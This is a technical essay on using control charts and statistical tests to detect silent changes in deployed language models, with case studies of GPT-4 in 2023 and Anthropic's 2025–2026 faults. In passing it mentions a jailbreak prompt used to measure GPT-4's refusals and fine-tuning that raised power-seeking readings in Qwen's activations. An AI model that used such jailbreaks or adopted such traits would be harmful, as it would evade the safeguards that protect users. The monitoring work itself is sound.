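Chauvin and colleagues evaluated B3IT on TinyChange, a test set introduced in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It contains versions of open models altered by fine-tuning on as little as one example, deleting a share of the weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The original set had 58 versions of each of five models, and Chauvin and colleagues extended it to nine models and smaller changes. Both papers compare tests on an unchanged model with tests on altered versions.

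Each result is an AUC, the probability that a test on an altered model produces a higher value than a test on the unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The cost is for running one test an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Paper | Method | Average AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
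| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Two-sample test | 0.67 | $146 |
| Chauvin and colleagues | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Two-sample test at temperature zero | 0.61 | $2.20 |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Two-sample test at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

B3IT is about 30 times cheaper than the two-sample test at similar accuracy. Its AUC was 0.87 even for models fine-tuned on a single example. The method based on first-token probabilities is cheaper still, but only 23% of endpoints in one survey returned those probabilities.

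The algebra test is the closest of these methods to a profile chart. Its statistic is the average absolute change in accuracy over 100 fixed questions, which resembles T2 without the scaling. In the earlier paper, it did better overall than the two-sample test, but Chauvin and colleagues found it weaker on fine-tuned models. The ranking evidently depends on the settings and the planted changes.

A high AUC is also a poor guide to performance at the low false-alarm rates that charts need. If the statistic is normally distributed with the same spread before and after a change, an AUC of 0.9 means a detection rate of 57% when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 22% when it is 0.5%. The published AUCs also average over obvious and barely detectable changes, so the AUC for a particular change can be much higher or lower.

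Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. They left out expensive endpoints, so the method may work less well on the most capable models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

Separately, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public announcement. They counted a change only if the statistic stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule reduces false alarms but delays every detection by several days.

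### Sensitive tests and harmless changes

A test that detects one step of fine-tuning is likely to detect many changes that users would never notice. Zhu and colleagues compared identical models on two types of graphics card. The two-sample test raised an alarm in 14% of comparisons for Llama and Mistral and 8% for Gemma, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. The rank-based test's alarm rate stayed between 6% and 9%. In another case, the two-sample test raised an alarm every time because an endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

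The size of a difference in text is also only a moderate guide to its importance. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sets of answers explained 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs of models wrote very different answers but had similar accuracy, often because both models failed in different ways.

Measuring the model's internal activations does not solve the problem. Kaplan used a published method to measure traits such as power-seeking in Qwen's activations. The readings rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the fine-tuning data, even when the model's answers with reasoning on had not changed. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful advice then did, and it did not make the model's answers more self-interested.

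An operator can make a sensitive test less prone to such alarms by including acceptable variation in the baseline, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they pooled data from two types of chip. However, the operator has to know in advance which changes are harmless, which is not always obvious. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, a seemingly safe change, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31 points.

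A chart of success rates is unaffected by wording changes that do not affect the score, so it should raise fewer alarms about such changes. But it needs many more queries to detect a small change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends its own test as a cheap first check that triggers a more thorough investigation, which could include a profile chart.

### The missing comparison

These studies show that planted changes are detectable, often with few queries, but none of them charted a response curve over time at a stated ARL0, so they do not show that a profile chart would detect the changes. To find out, someone would have to run a profile chart, a chart of the average and a two-sample test on the same planted changes, with the same number of queries and the same ARL0.

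An experimenter could install an open model on fixed hardware and use the ten-length probe set to collect the usual 1,000 answers a day. The average, T1 and the two-sample distance can all be computed from the same answers, so they need the same number of queries. This version of the experiment therefore compares only the statistics.

A second version of the comparison should give each method the same number of tokens, with prompts chosen separately for each. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, one two-sample test used about 29,000 input tokens. The ten-length probe set uses 25.6 million a day, enough for almost 900 such tests. The curve chart could perform much worse than the other methods on changes that affect all answers, and any advantage would be on faults that appear only in long inputs.

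The planted changes should include some that affect every length and some that affect only a few:

- quantization to 8 and 4 bits
- fine-tuning on rising shares of wrong answers
- software that cuts the middle out of inputs longer than 32,000 tokens
- fine-tuning on short texts only, which might weaken the use of long ones
- harmless changes, such as a different type of graphics card or an instruction to write shorter sentences.

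Setting an equal ARL0 takes the most data. The standard deviation of run lengths is about equal to their mean, so estimating an ARL0 of 200 days to within 10% takes about 100 runs, or 20,000 unchanged days, which is more than anyone can collect in practice. Chauvin and colleagues avoided a similar problem by sampling each prompt 5,000 times and drawing their tests at random from the stored answers. With long inputs, 100 passes through the probe set might be more realistic, but would still use 2.56 billion input tokens for each version of the model. Limiting inputs to 16,000 tokens would cut this by seven-eighths, though the test would then exclude faults in longer inputs. To include the variation between days, the experimenter should spread the passes over several weeks and draw whole passes as well as single answers.

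The earlier assumptions about the ten-length chart give testable predictions. At an ARL0 of 200, a chart of the average should take about 19 days to detect a fall of 0.15 at one length, while T1 should take less than two. For a fall of 0.02 at every length, the chart of the average should take about nine days, while T1 should signal no more often than it does when nothing has changed, because centring removes the fall. These assumptions give no comparable prediction for the two-sample test, because a wrong answer can differ from a right one by a single token or by every token.

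The experimenter should also report how often each method raises an alarm after the harmless changes. If the two-sample test detected every planted change first but also raised an alarm after every change of graphics card, an operator might still prefer the curve chart. But if most planted changes lowered the success rate by similar amounts at every length, a chart of the average would detect them sooner, and there would be little reason to chart a curve.

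## Finding out what an alarm means

In a test with planted changes, the experimenter knows why the chart raised an alarm. On a working system, the operator knows only that the latest curve is unusual compared with the baseline. Five steps narrow down the cause:

1. Repeat the measurement.
2. Check the grader and the test software.
3. Rerun a pinned older version of the model, if there is one.
4. Find the part of the curve that moved.
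5. Look for an update or fault that could explain the change.

Repeating the run and checking the grader come first because they can show that the system has not changed at all.

### Repeating the measurement

If the alarm happened by chance, a fresh run has only a 0.005 probability of raising another, which is the false-alarm rate used here. The operator should repeat the probe set immediately, and again the next day because runs in the same hour share that hour's conditions.

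A repeat without an alarm is weaker evidence. At this false-alarm rate, T1 detects a fall of 0.15 at 16,000 tokens on 61% of days, so a single repeat would miss it 39% of the time. It is better to run the 100 questions four more times at only the suspicious length. At 16,000 tokens, this uses 6.4 million input tokens, a quarter of the daily probe set. If the runs are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.02, so a fall of 0.15 is 7.5 standard deviations. The operator should estimate the size of the fall from the repeats alone, because the reading that caused the alarm was probably extreme partly by chance.

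### Checking the grader and the test software

Switching to a new version of an AI grader can change scores more than most changes to the system being graded. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 language models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The share of identical papers rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with a later version of Claude Opus than with an earlier one. For Gemini, the difference was 53 points. When Guo reran the same version on 22 to 24 papers, at most five verdicts changed. On a control chart, switching to the later version would have looked like a sharp drop in the quality of the papers.

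Telling the grader to expect a 30% acceptance rate did not help. The two Opus versions still differed by 79 points, partly because the later one found more to criticise. In neutral rewrites of the reviews, it listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version. Another model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the later version's criticisms and 87% of the earlier one's, so the harsher grader was mostly more thorough, not mistaken.

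Updating a grader can make it harsher or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three grader updates on research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and Gemma became stricter on specially constructed proposals but not clearly so on ordinary ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written reasons still addressed each proposal individually. *LLM Judges as Raters* found a change in severity after each of the five updates it examined, and the direction varied even within one family of models.

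The shape of a curve cannot show whether the grader or the system changed. A grader that starts to reject one correct answer in ten lowers a success rate of 0.95 by 0.095, but a rate of 0.60 by 0.06. This both lowers and flattens the curve across the ten lengths, as a real fault in the system might.

Re-grading stored baseline answers separates a change in the grader from a change in the system. Suppose the success rate at 16,000 tokens falls from 0.80 to 0.65, and today's grader gives the stored answers a rate of 0.66. The change in the grader then accounts for 0.14 of the fall, leaving 0.01 for the system. This check needs few answers because their text is the same both times. If 14 of 100 verdicts change from right to wrong and none change the other way, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.0001).

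The remedy for a changed grader depends on how it changed. Zhang and Yang recommend a simple correction if all scores have shifted but kept their order, and re-grading if some answers have changed rank. They advise against using a grader that gives almost everything the same score. They estimate that about 200 test gradings are enough to tell these cases apart. For a control chart, re-grading the whole baseline is safer even when a correction might be enough, because the control limits depend on the spread of the scores as well as their average.

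*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates the comparison for live traffic. The method uses 200 "anchors", stored answers that people have scored. After every five new answers, the grader rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The main test checks for a fall in the scores of new answers, and a second test checks for a change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores on the anchors. A change in the system cannot affect that gap. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or within a set number of answers after it, the method attributes the change to the grader.

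Li tried this with a stricter grading prompt, which lowered most scores. With a wait of 300 answers for the anchor test to catch up, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 10 of 120 runs on one data set and in none of 120 on another. With only 50 anchors, a quarter as many re-gradings and a shorter wait, it attributed an artificial change in the grader to the system in 48 of 60 runs on one data set and 58 of 60 on the other. An operator with a daily probe set can avoid waiting for the anchor test by re-grading all the anchors as soon as an alarm occurs. If the grader and the system have both changed, Li's method reports only the grader change, so the operator still has to compare old and new answers under the same grader.

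Re-grading stored answers cannot show whether an unchanged grader scores a new style of answer fairly, so the operator should read some of the new failures. Running the stored answers through all of the test software, not just the grader, also reveals changes in how the software extracts or checks answers.

### Older versions and the shape of the change

A pinned version is a copy of the model that the provider promises not to change. If its curve still matches its baseline but the current version's curve has moved, the model or its settings probably changed. If both curves have moved, the grader, the test software or the provider's servers are more likely causes. A version that only keeps the same name can't serve as the pinned version, because its behaviour may change. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance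 of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The statistic that crossed its limit suggests where to look next. The causes in the table are reasonable first guesses, not research findings.

| Over its limit | Change in the curve | Causes to check first |
|---|---|---|
| D, or the EWMA of the mean | Similar fall at every length | Grader, system prompt, reasoning setting |
| T1 | Large fall at one length | Truncated inputs, a new length limit |
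| T2 | Moderate changes at many lengths | New model version, compression of long inputs |
| T² only | Unusual amount of a familiar pattern | Harder questions, if they change daily |
| SPE | A pattern absent from Phase I | Faults limited to certain lengths or tasks |

If the operator charts several curves together, such as one for retrieval and one for coding, Centofanti gives formulas for how much each curve contributes. For curve k, the contributions are

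to T²: Σₗ (ξₗ/ηₗ) ∫ Zₖ(t) ψₗₖ(t) dt

to SPE: ∫ (Zₖ(t) − Z_L,ₖ(t))² dt,

where Zₖ, ψₗₖ and Z_L,ₖ are the parts of the standardised curves, the patterns and the reproduced curves that belong to curve k. The contributions add up to T² and SPE. The operator compares each one with its usual range in Phase I, because some curves always contribute more than others.

The same idea works for single points. In the earlier example with daily changes in question difficulty, a fall of 0.15 at 16,000 tokens raised the average SPE to 11.9. The 16,000-token point contributes 9.3 of this and each of the other nine points contributes about 0.3, so the contributions show which length is faulty.

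### Looking for a matching update or fault

A matching date is, by itself, weak evidence that an update caused an alarm. If a provider announces changes at random times, on average every two weeks, there is a 30% chance that at least one announcement falls within two days of a false alarm. The update should also be able to explain why that part of the curve moved. An operator who controls the system can test this explanation by undoing the update and measuring again.

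Users of a hosted model often have to ask the provider what caused an alarm. In December 2025, the monitoring system of Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. But another provider's endpoint set off an alarm at almost every measurement in November 2025. Nobody could match so many alarms to separate events, and a baseline for that endpoint would have to include its constant variation.

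A change to the model's instructions may also cause an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The table gives some of the results.

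| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Answered sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

Chance does not explain these differences. Chen and colleagues gave the opinion survey twice to each version of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but answers from the two versions differed on about 27%.

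In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that many people confused the two when they took GPT-4's fall in accuracy on prime numbers as proof that it had become less capable. The first version of the study that reported the fall had tested only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, usually without checking for divisors.

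Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the figures in the table come from that revision. GPT-4's results differ by type of number, which the average doesn't show.

| Numbers | Correct in March | Correct in June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 98% | 2% |
| 500 composites | 70% | almost 100% |

The 70% shows that the March version was doing more than guessing "prime". The disagreement probably arises because the two sets of composites differ. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a prime factor below 30, which make up about 95% of those between 1,000 and 20,000. The March version could recognise easy composites, such as even numbers, so their criticism applies mainly to the hard ones.

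Even so, the results do not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. In March, the prompt's instruction to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, GPT-4 no longer followed that instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. A different prompt might still have produced step-by-step answers.

The code result arose because GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code in June, and the test software could not run code with those marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems, the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the code got worse. The marks could still break a customer's product, so an alarm about them would have been useful even if the model's ability had not declined.

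### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the first, which began on 5 August, initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests greatly increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

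The daily ten-length chart would probably have missed the fault in August. About 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so even if every one had produced a wrong answer, the average success rate would have fallen by only 0.007, or half a standard deviation. The EWMA would have needed about 40 days to detect that drop, and this phase lasted 24 days.

The chart had a better chance of detecting the fault in the last week. If misrouted requests lost a quarter of their right answers, misrouting a steady 16% of requests would lower the average by 0.033, which the EWMA would detect in about three days. But 16% was the peak, so the average fall over a day was presumably smaller. If the fault affected all lengths alike, charting the curve would have had no advantage over charting the average.

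The routing also tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so a probe run consisting of a single conversation could be almost entirely affected one day and normal the next. An operator who repeated the run and saw a normal curve might wrongly dismiss the alarm.

The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. A success curve is a poor way to detect this fault. If one answer in 1,000 contained such a character, the success rate would fall by at most 0.001, but a simple search of 1,000 answers a day would find at least one on 63% of days. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

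The remaining fault sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on details such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the relevant change for Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the fault in that model.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. According to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped isolate the faults. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on the systems its customers use. Separate charts for each model and platform would also help, because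 pooling the data mixes faults with different dates and symptoms.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode in spring 2026 shows that a probe set has to use the same product as the users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes:

- **Reasoning effort:** on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
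- **Lost reasoning:** from 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- **Shorter answers:** from 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers and made Claude's code worse.

None of these affected the API, the interface through which other software sends prompts directly to the model. A probe set sent through the API would therefore have raised no alarm, which would have been correct for the API but misleading for users of Claude Code. Even inside Claude Code, probes that each started a fresh session would have missed the deleted reasoning, because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

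Anthropic's evaluations initially did not detect these problems either. The company identified the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each removal, which revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If a change lowered all ten success rates by three percentage points, the EWMA would take about three days on average to raise an alarm, and the instruction was in use for only four days.

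### Harmless alarms and missed changes

An alarm is evidence that behaviour differs from the baseline, but the difference may be an improvement. Between March and June 2023, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell. When the questions came with a well-known prompt designed to get around its refusals, the share fell from 78% to 31%. A chart of either share would have raised an alarm about a model that had become safer in this respect. To decide whether a change is harmful, the operator has to compare the new behaviour with specification limits, which are based on what users need.

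The absence of an alarm does not show that a system is safe, because the probes may not test the behaviour that has changed. Kaplan's model trained on 75% harmful advice seemed almost unchanged until Kaplan switched off its reasoning. The grader can also fail to recognise a new kind of bad answer, in which case the score stays the same.

Even for behaviour that the probes cover, the operator should say how large a change could have gone unnoticed. After 30 days without an EWMA alarm, a lasting fall of 0.02 at every length is very unlikely. A fall of 0.01 would still have more than a one-in-ten chance of going undetected for that long.

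## Keeping a baseline when the system is updated

A manufacturer usually wants each board to be like the last one, but developers update an AI system to change its outputs. Suppose an update raises the success rate by 0.10 at each of the five longest context lengths. T2 adds up absolute deviations, so at a 5% false-alarm rate it raises an alarm on 80% of days, just as it would if the success rate had fallen by the same amount. The alarm correctly indicates that the curve has moved, but it gives the operator no reason to reject the update.

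The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a system is good enough, either, because a system that has always fallen short of what users need stays in control. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, list comparison baselines and acceptable operating ranges separately among the things to define before monitoring starts. The baseline gives the control limits, and the acceptable range gives the specification limits. Frequent updates make the baseline harder to maintain and require the operator to use the specification limits more often, because each update needs a decision.

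### Announced, silent and continuous updates

An announced update has a known date, so detecting the change doesn't require a chart. A new baseline replaces the old one on that date.

A chart can reveal an unannounced update only if the baseline was complete before the update. Suppose an update falls halfway through a 30-day baseline and lowers the mean of the ten-length curve by 0.05. The baseline then mixes two versions, and the standard deviation of the daily mean rises from 0.0126 to about 0.028. The resulting control limits are more than twice as wide as they would be for either version alone.

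Some systems change even when no one installs an update. An assistant that saves notes on past conversations may answer the same prompt differently next week, and one that searches a company's documents changes whenever an employee edits them. The operator can run the probe set on a saved copy of the memory and documents so that results from different days are comparable. But a chart of those results would miss faults in the live memory, so the operator would need a second chart to detect them.

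Many versions will be replaced before a good baseline can be collected. Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes, or about one per endpoint every 150 days. If changes come at random at that rate, there is a 73% chance of at least one during the 199 days that conformal limits need for a false-alarm rate of 0.005. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found suspected changes on a smaller share of endpoints, which implies a chance of about one in four. Products can change faster than the models behind them. Anthropic's account of the problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 includes six changes in 47 days, counting the corrections, and the longest gap between them was 22 days, too short for even a 30-day baseline.

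### Fixed and moving baselines

Helm and colleagues simulated a system that changes continuously. Each of its five agents used GPT-4o mini and had a memory of questions and answers. There were 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed from time to time. At each step, an agent picked another agent at random, asked it five questions and could store the replies.

In one version, the agents never replaced an answer they already had. Their responses soon stopped changing, but their accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. Agents that did replace old answers were much more accurate on those questions, and their responses kept shifting, so a stable control chart would have been a sign of poor accuracy in this system.

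Helm and colleagues then charted the agents that kept learning. With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the charted number drifted downwards and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were working as intended. With a moving baseline, which recalculated the mean and standard deviation from the latest 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits. This was a single simulated run, and the method calculated each point using data from later steps as well as earlier ones. A live chart would not have the later data, so it might behave differently.

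A serious drawback of the moving baseline, as Helm and colleagues prove, is that it absorbs any lasting shift once the whole window lies after the shift. If today's value and every value in the window have moved by the same amount, the difference between today's value and the window's mean is unchanged, and so is the standard deviation. With a 200-step window, the chance of an alarm therefore returns to the false-alarm rate 200 steps after the shift. The proof assumes the values are independent and nothing else changes. A cumulative sum chart has the same problem if its reference moves. Its sum still includes the evidence accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but no more accumulates afterwards.

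The chance to detect a shift can disappear much sooner. Suppose the mean of the ten-length curve falls by 0.05 and stays at the new level, and the operator calculates three-sigma limits from the previous 20 days. The chance of an alarm is about 83% on the first day, 40% on the second and 12% on the third. By the fifth day it is below 1%. The centre line has moved only a fifth of the way to the new level by then, but the window contains values from both levels, so its standard deviation has almost doubled and the limits have widened. An operator can prevent much of this by leaving any curve that raised an alarm out of the window until somebody has explained it.

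That precaution does not help with a slow decline. If the mean falls by d a day, today's expected value lies below the mean of the previous w days by

d × (1 + 2 + … + w)/w = d(w + 1)/2.

If the score falls by 0.001 a day and the baseline is the mean of the previous 20 days, the gap between them is 0.0105, which is less than one daily standard deviation. The gap stays the same however long the decline continues, although the total loss after 100 days is 0.10. If the operator knows the standard deviation and uses three-sigma limits, the chart raises an alarm about once every 70 days. A repeat measurement would almost always look normal, so the operator would probably dismiss the alarm.

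The simplest remedy is to keep the original reference curve and chart the distance from it as well. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 and a fixed, accurately known centre would be expected to cross its limit on the 17th day of the same decline, when the loss is 0.017. Keeping the original curve adds a second chart, and the two charts must share the overall false-alarm rate. After the operator accepts an update that changes the curve, the chart against the original would raise an alarm almost every day if it kept its control limits, so it then needs a specification limit instead, such as a maximum total loss of 0.02.

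### Charts that need only a short baseline

Collecting a new baseline for every version avoids mixing data from different versions, but it leaves little time for monitoring. If a version lasts 30 days and its baseline takes 30 days to collect, monitoring never starts. Several methods therefore start monitoring with less baseline data.

The change-point chart by Zou and colleagues does not need a finished reference curve. After each new curve, it considers every possible date for a change. For a change after curve k, it compares the average of the first k curves with the average of the remaining t − k. Without smoothing, the statistic is

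[k(t − k)/t] × Σ d(x)²/σ²,

where d(x) is the difference between the two averages at point x and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The full version smooths the differences and lets the data determine how much. The chart raises an alarm if the largest value over all k is above the limit, and that k is the estimated date of the change.

Zou and colleagues recommend at least eight baseline curves with more than 50 points each, compared with 40 curves for the smoothed EWMA of 2008. Fewer curves are enough because the baseline is needed mainly to estimate the noise distribution, and eight curves of 50 points provide 400 readings for that. A chart that tests at ten lengths provides only 80 readings in eight days and would need 40 days to reach 400. To start after eight days, the operator would have to test at more lengths or use the noise distribution from earlier versions.

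A short baseline also limits what the chart can detect. With k curves before the change, the factor k(t − k)/t never exceeds k, however many curves follow, because later curves don't reduce the uncertainty in the old average. If the ten-length chart has eight curves from before a change, a fall of 0.01 in the mean can amount to at most 2.2 standard errors, and a fall of 0.02 to at most 4.5.

The simulations by Zou and colleagues show the same limit. They compared smoothed EWMAs on a change that began after 20 in-control curves and increased steadily along each curve. The table adds the change-point chart to that comparison and gives the average number of curves between the change and an alarm, with an ARL0 of 200.

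| Size at the far end, in noise standard deviations | Change-point chart | Self-starting smoothed EWMA | Smoothed EWMA with a known baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 132 | 151 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

A self-starting chart updates its reference after every curve that raises no alarm. It was slower than the change-point chart in all four cases, probably because changed curves entered the reference before the chart detected the change. For large changes, the change-point chart did better than the EWMA with a known baseline. For small changes, the change-point chart took almost four times as long as the EWMA, and few AI systems would stay the same for 132 days.

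On the silicon-wafer data, the change-point chart had eight baseline curves and raised its alarm at the third inferior curve, as the 2008 chart had. It also correctly placed the change just before the first inferior curve. The self-starting EWMA had not raised an alarm by the third. Nine new curves are too few to show which chart is better, but an estimate of when the change happened would help someone looking for a silent update.

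For a single number, such as the mean of the curve, a self-starting chart can also be distribution-free. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (Li, 2017) describes a chart that uses earlier values to divide the number line into intervals that a new value is equally likely to fall into, such as ten intervals with a probability of one tenth each. These probabilities are the same for any continuous distribution, so the same control limits apply. The chart accumulates evidence that new values fall into some intervals too often, and recalculates the intervals after every observation. It keeps separate sums for upward shifts, downward shifts, wider spread and narrower spread, so the sum that crosses the limit indicates the kind of change.

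With 20 starting observations and a target ARL0 of 200, the simulated ARL0 was between 194 and 202 for normal, heavy-tailed and skewed data. With ten starting observations, it fell as low as 181. An operator could therefore start charting the curve's mean after 20 days and expect a false-alarm rate close to the target. The mean of ten success rates changes in steps of 0.001, so ties would be uncommon. But the chart would be insensitive to small changes at first, and any change it missed would gradually become part of its baseline.

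Factories that make small batches have a similar problem, because each production run ends after a limited number of inspections. Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, explains that the ordinary ARL means less there, since it counts inspections that will never take place. Short-run methods use a truncated average run length, which stops counting at the end of the run. For 30 independent curves with a false-alarm rate of 0.005 each, it is

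(1 − 0.995³⁰)/0.005 = 27.9 curves.

An operator might find the chance of a false alarm during the version's life easier to use. In this case, it is 14%.

A short-run design helps an operator choose limits for a version with a known end date, but it does not necessarily shorten the baseline. Tran monitors the ratio of two measurements and finds that at least 100 baseline samples are needed to keep the truncated run length within about 1% of its target. Tran also mentions short-run charts that do not require a known variance. For an AI system, several runs on the same day could supply a variance estimate for such a chart, but that estimate would leave out the variation between days.

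### Borrowing variation from earlier versions

An update may change a system's average scores without changing how much its scores vary from day to day. If so, the operator can estimate the variation from earlier versions and needs new data only to estimate the new average. To pool the earlier data, the operator subtracts each version's average curve from its daily curves. Five earlier versions with 30 days each then provide 150 deviations, compared with ten from the first ten days of a new version.

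The limits still have to allow for uncertainty in the new centre. If the centre comes from n days and σ is the daily standard deviation, the difference between a new daily value and the centre has a standard deviation of

σ√(1 + 1/n).

With a ten-day baseline, the standard deviation of the difference between a new curve and the estimated centre is only 5% more than σ, so a chart that tests each curve separately can start early. The EWMA with λ = 0.2 is affected much more, because the error in a ten-day centre is almost as large as the EWMA's own standard deviation. The limit for the curve's mean rises from about 0.0126 to 0.0174. After a fall of 0.02, the expected EWMA then crosses the limit on the tenth day instead of the fifth.

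Borrowing standard deviations from earlier versions fails if the new version varies more or less than they did. For example, if the success rate at one length rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the standard deviation falls from 0.040 to 0.022 by the formula for independent prompts. An operator who kept the old value would have limits almost twice as wide as necessary at that length. The first ten days of a new version provide only a weak check, because a standard deviation estimated from them has a standard error of about 24%. The operator should rescale the old standard deviations to match the new success rates, then replace them with estimates from the new version as data arrive.

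### Testing whether an update is acceptable

None of these charts can decide whether an update is good enough. For that, the operator needs a specification limit and a test that requires evidence of acceptability. Suppose users can tolerate a fall of up to 0.02 in the mean success rate. This figure is the margin, Δ. If D is the new version's measured mean minus the old one's, and s is the standard error of D, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level accepts the update if

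D − 1.645s > −Δ.

If the true fall is as large as the margin, the test wrongly accepts the update 5% of the time. An equivalence test also requires D + 1.645s to be below Δ, which applies the same margin to a rise. It suits measures such as the refusal rate on borderline requests, where both a rise and a fall can be harmful.

An ordinary test for a difference requires evidence that the new version is worse, while a non-inferiority test requires evidence that it is not unacceptably worse. A single run of each version gives too little data for either test. With s at 0.018, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a real fall of 0.02 about 70% of the time, and a careless operator might read "no significant difference" as approval. The non-inferiority test would accept a version exactly as good as the old one only 30% of the time.

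More runs reduce both errors. With seven runs of each version, the non-inferiority test accepts an equally good version about 90% of the time. A margin of 0.01 would require 28 runs of each.

A margin for the mean does not protect users who depend on one context length, so the operator can set a margin at each of the ten lengths and require the new version to pass at all of them. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a version that is unacceptable at any length has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But a good version has ten chances to fail. With a margin of 0.05 at each length, each version needs 21 runs to give a new version that is as good as the old one a 90% chance of passing at every length. The new version's runs alone use about 540 million input tokens.

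The operator should compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, ten updates could each lose an acceptable 0.01 and together lose 0.10.

### Change control plans for medical AI

US regulation of medical devices already uses this approach. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer describe future updates in a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those updates without a new application. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 version listed the same three parts.

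The 2024 text calls for the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, on data not used for training. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The FDA suggests limits on how far automatic updates may go. It also asks how the manufacturer will monitor the device after an update and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

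In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software warns of sudden deterioration in hospital patients. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) within a set margin of the original's. An update that does both can go ahead. In another scenario, the retrained software can also predict deterioration before it starts. Although this is an improvement, the manufacturer cannot advertise it without a new application, because the plan contained no test for it.

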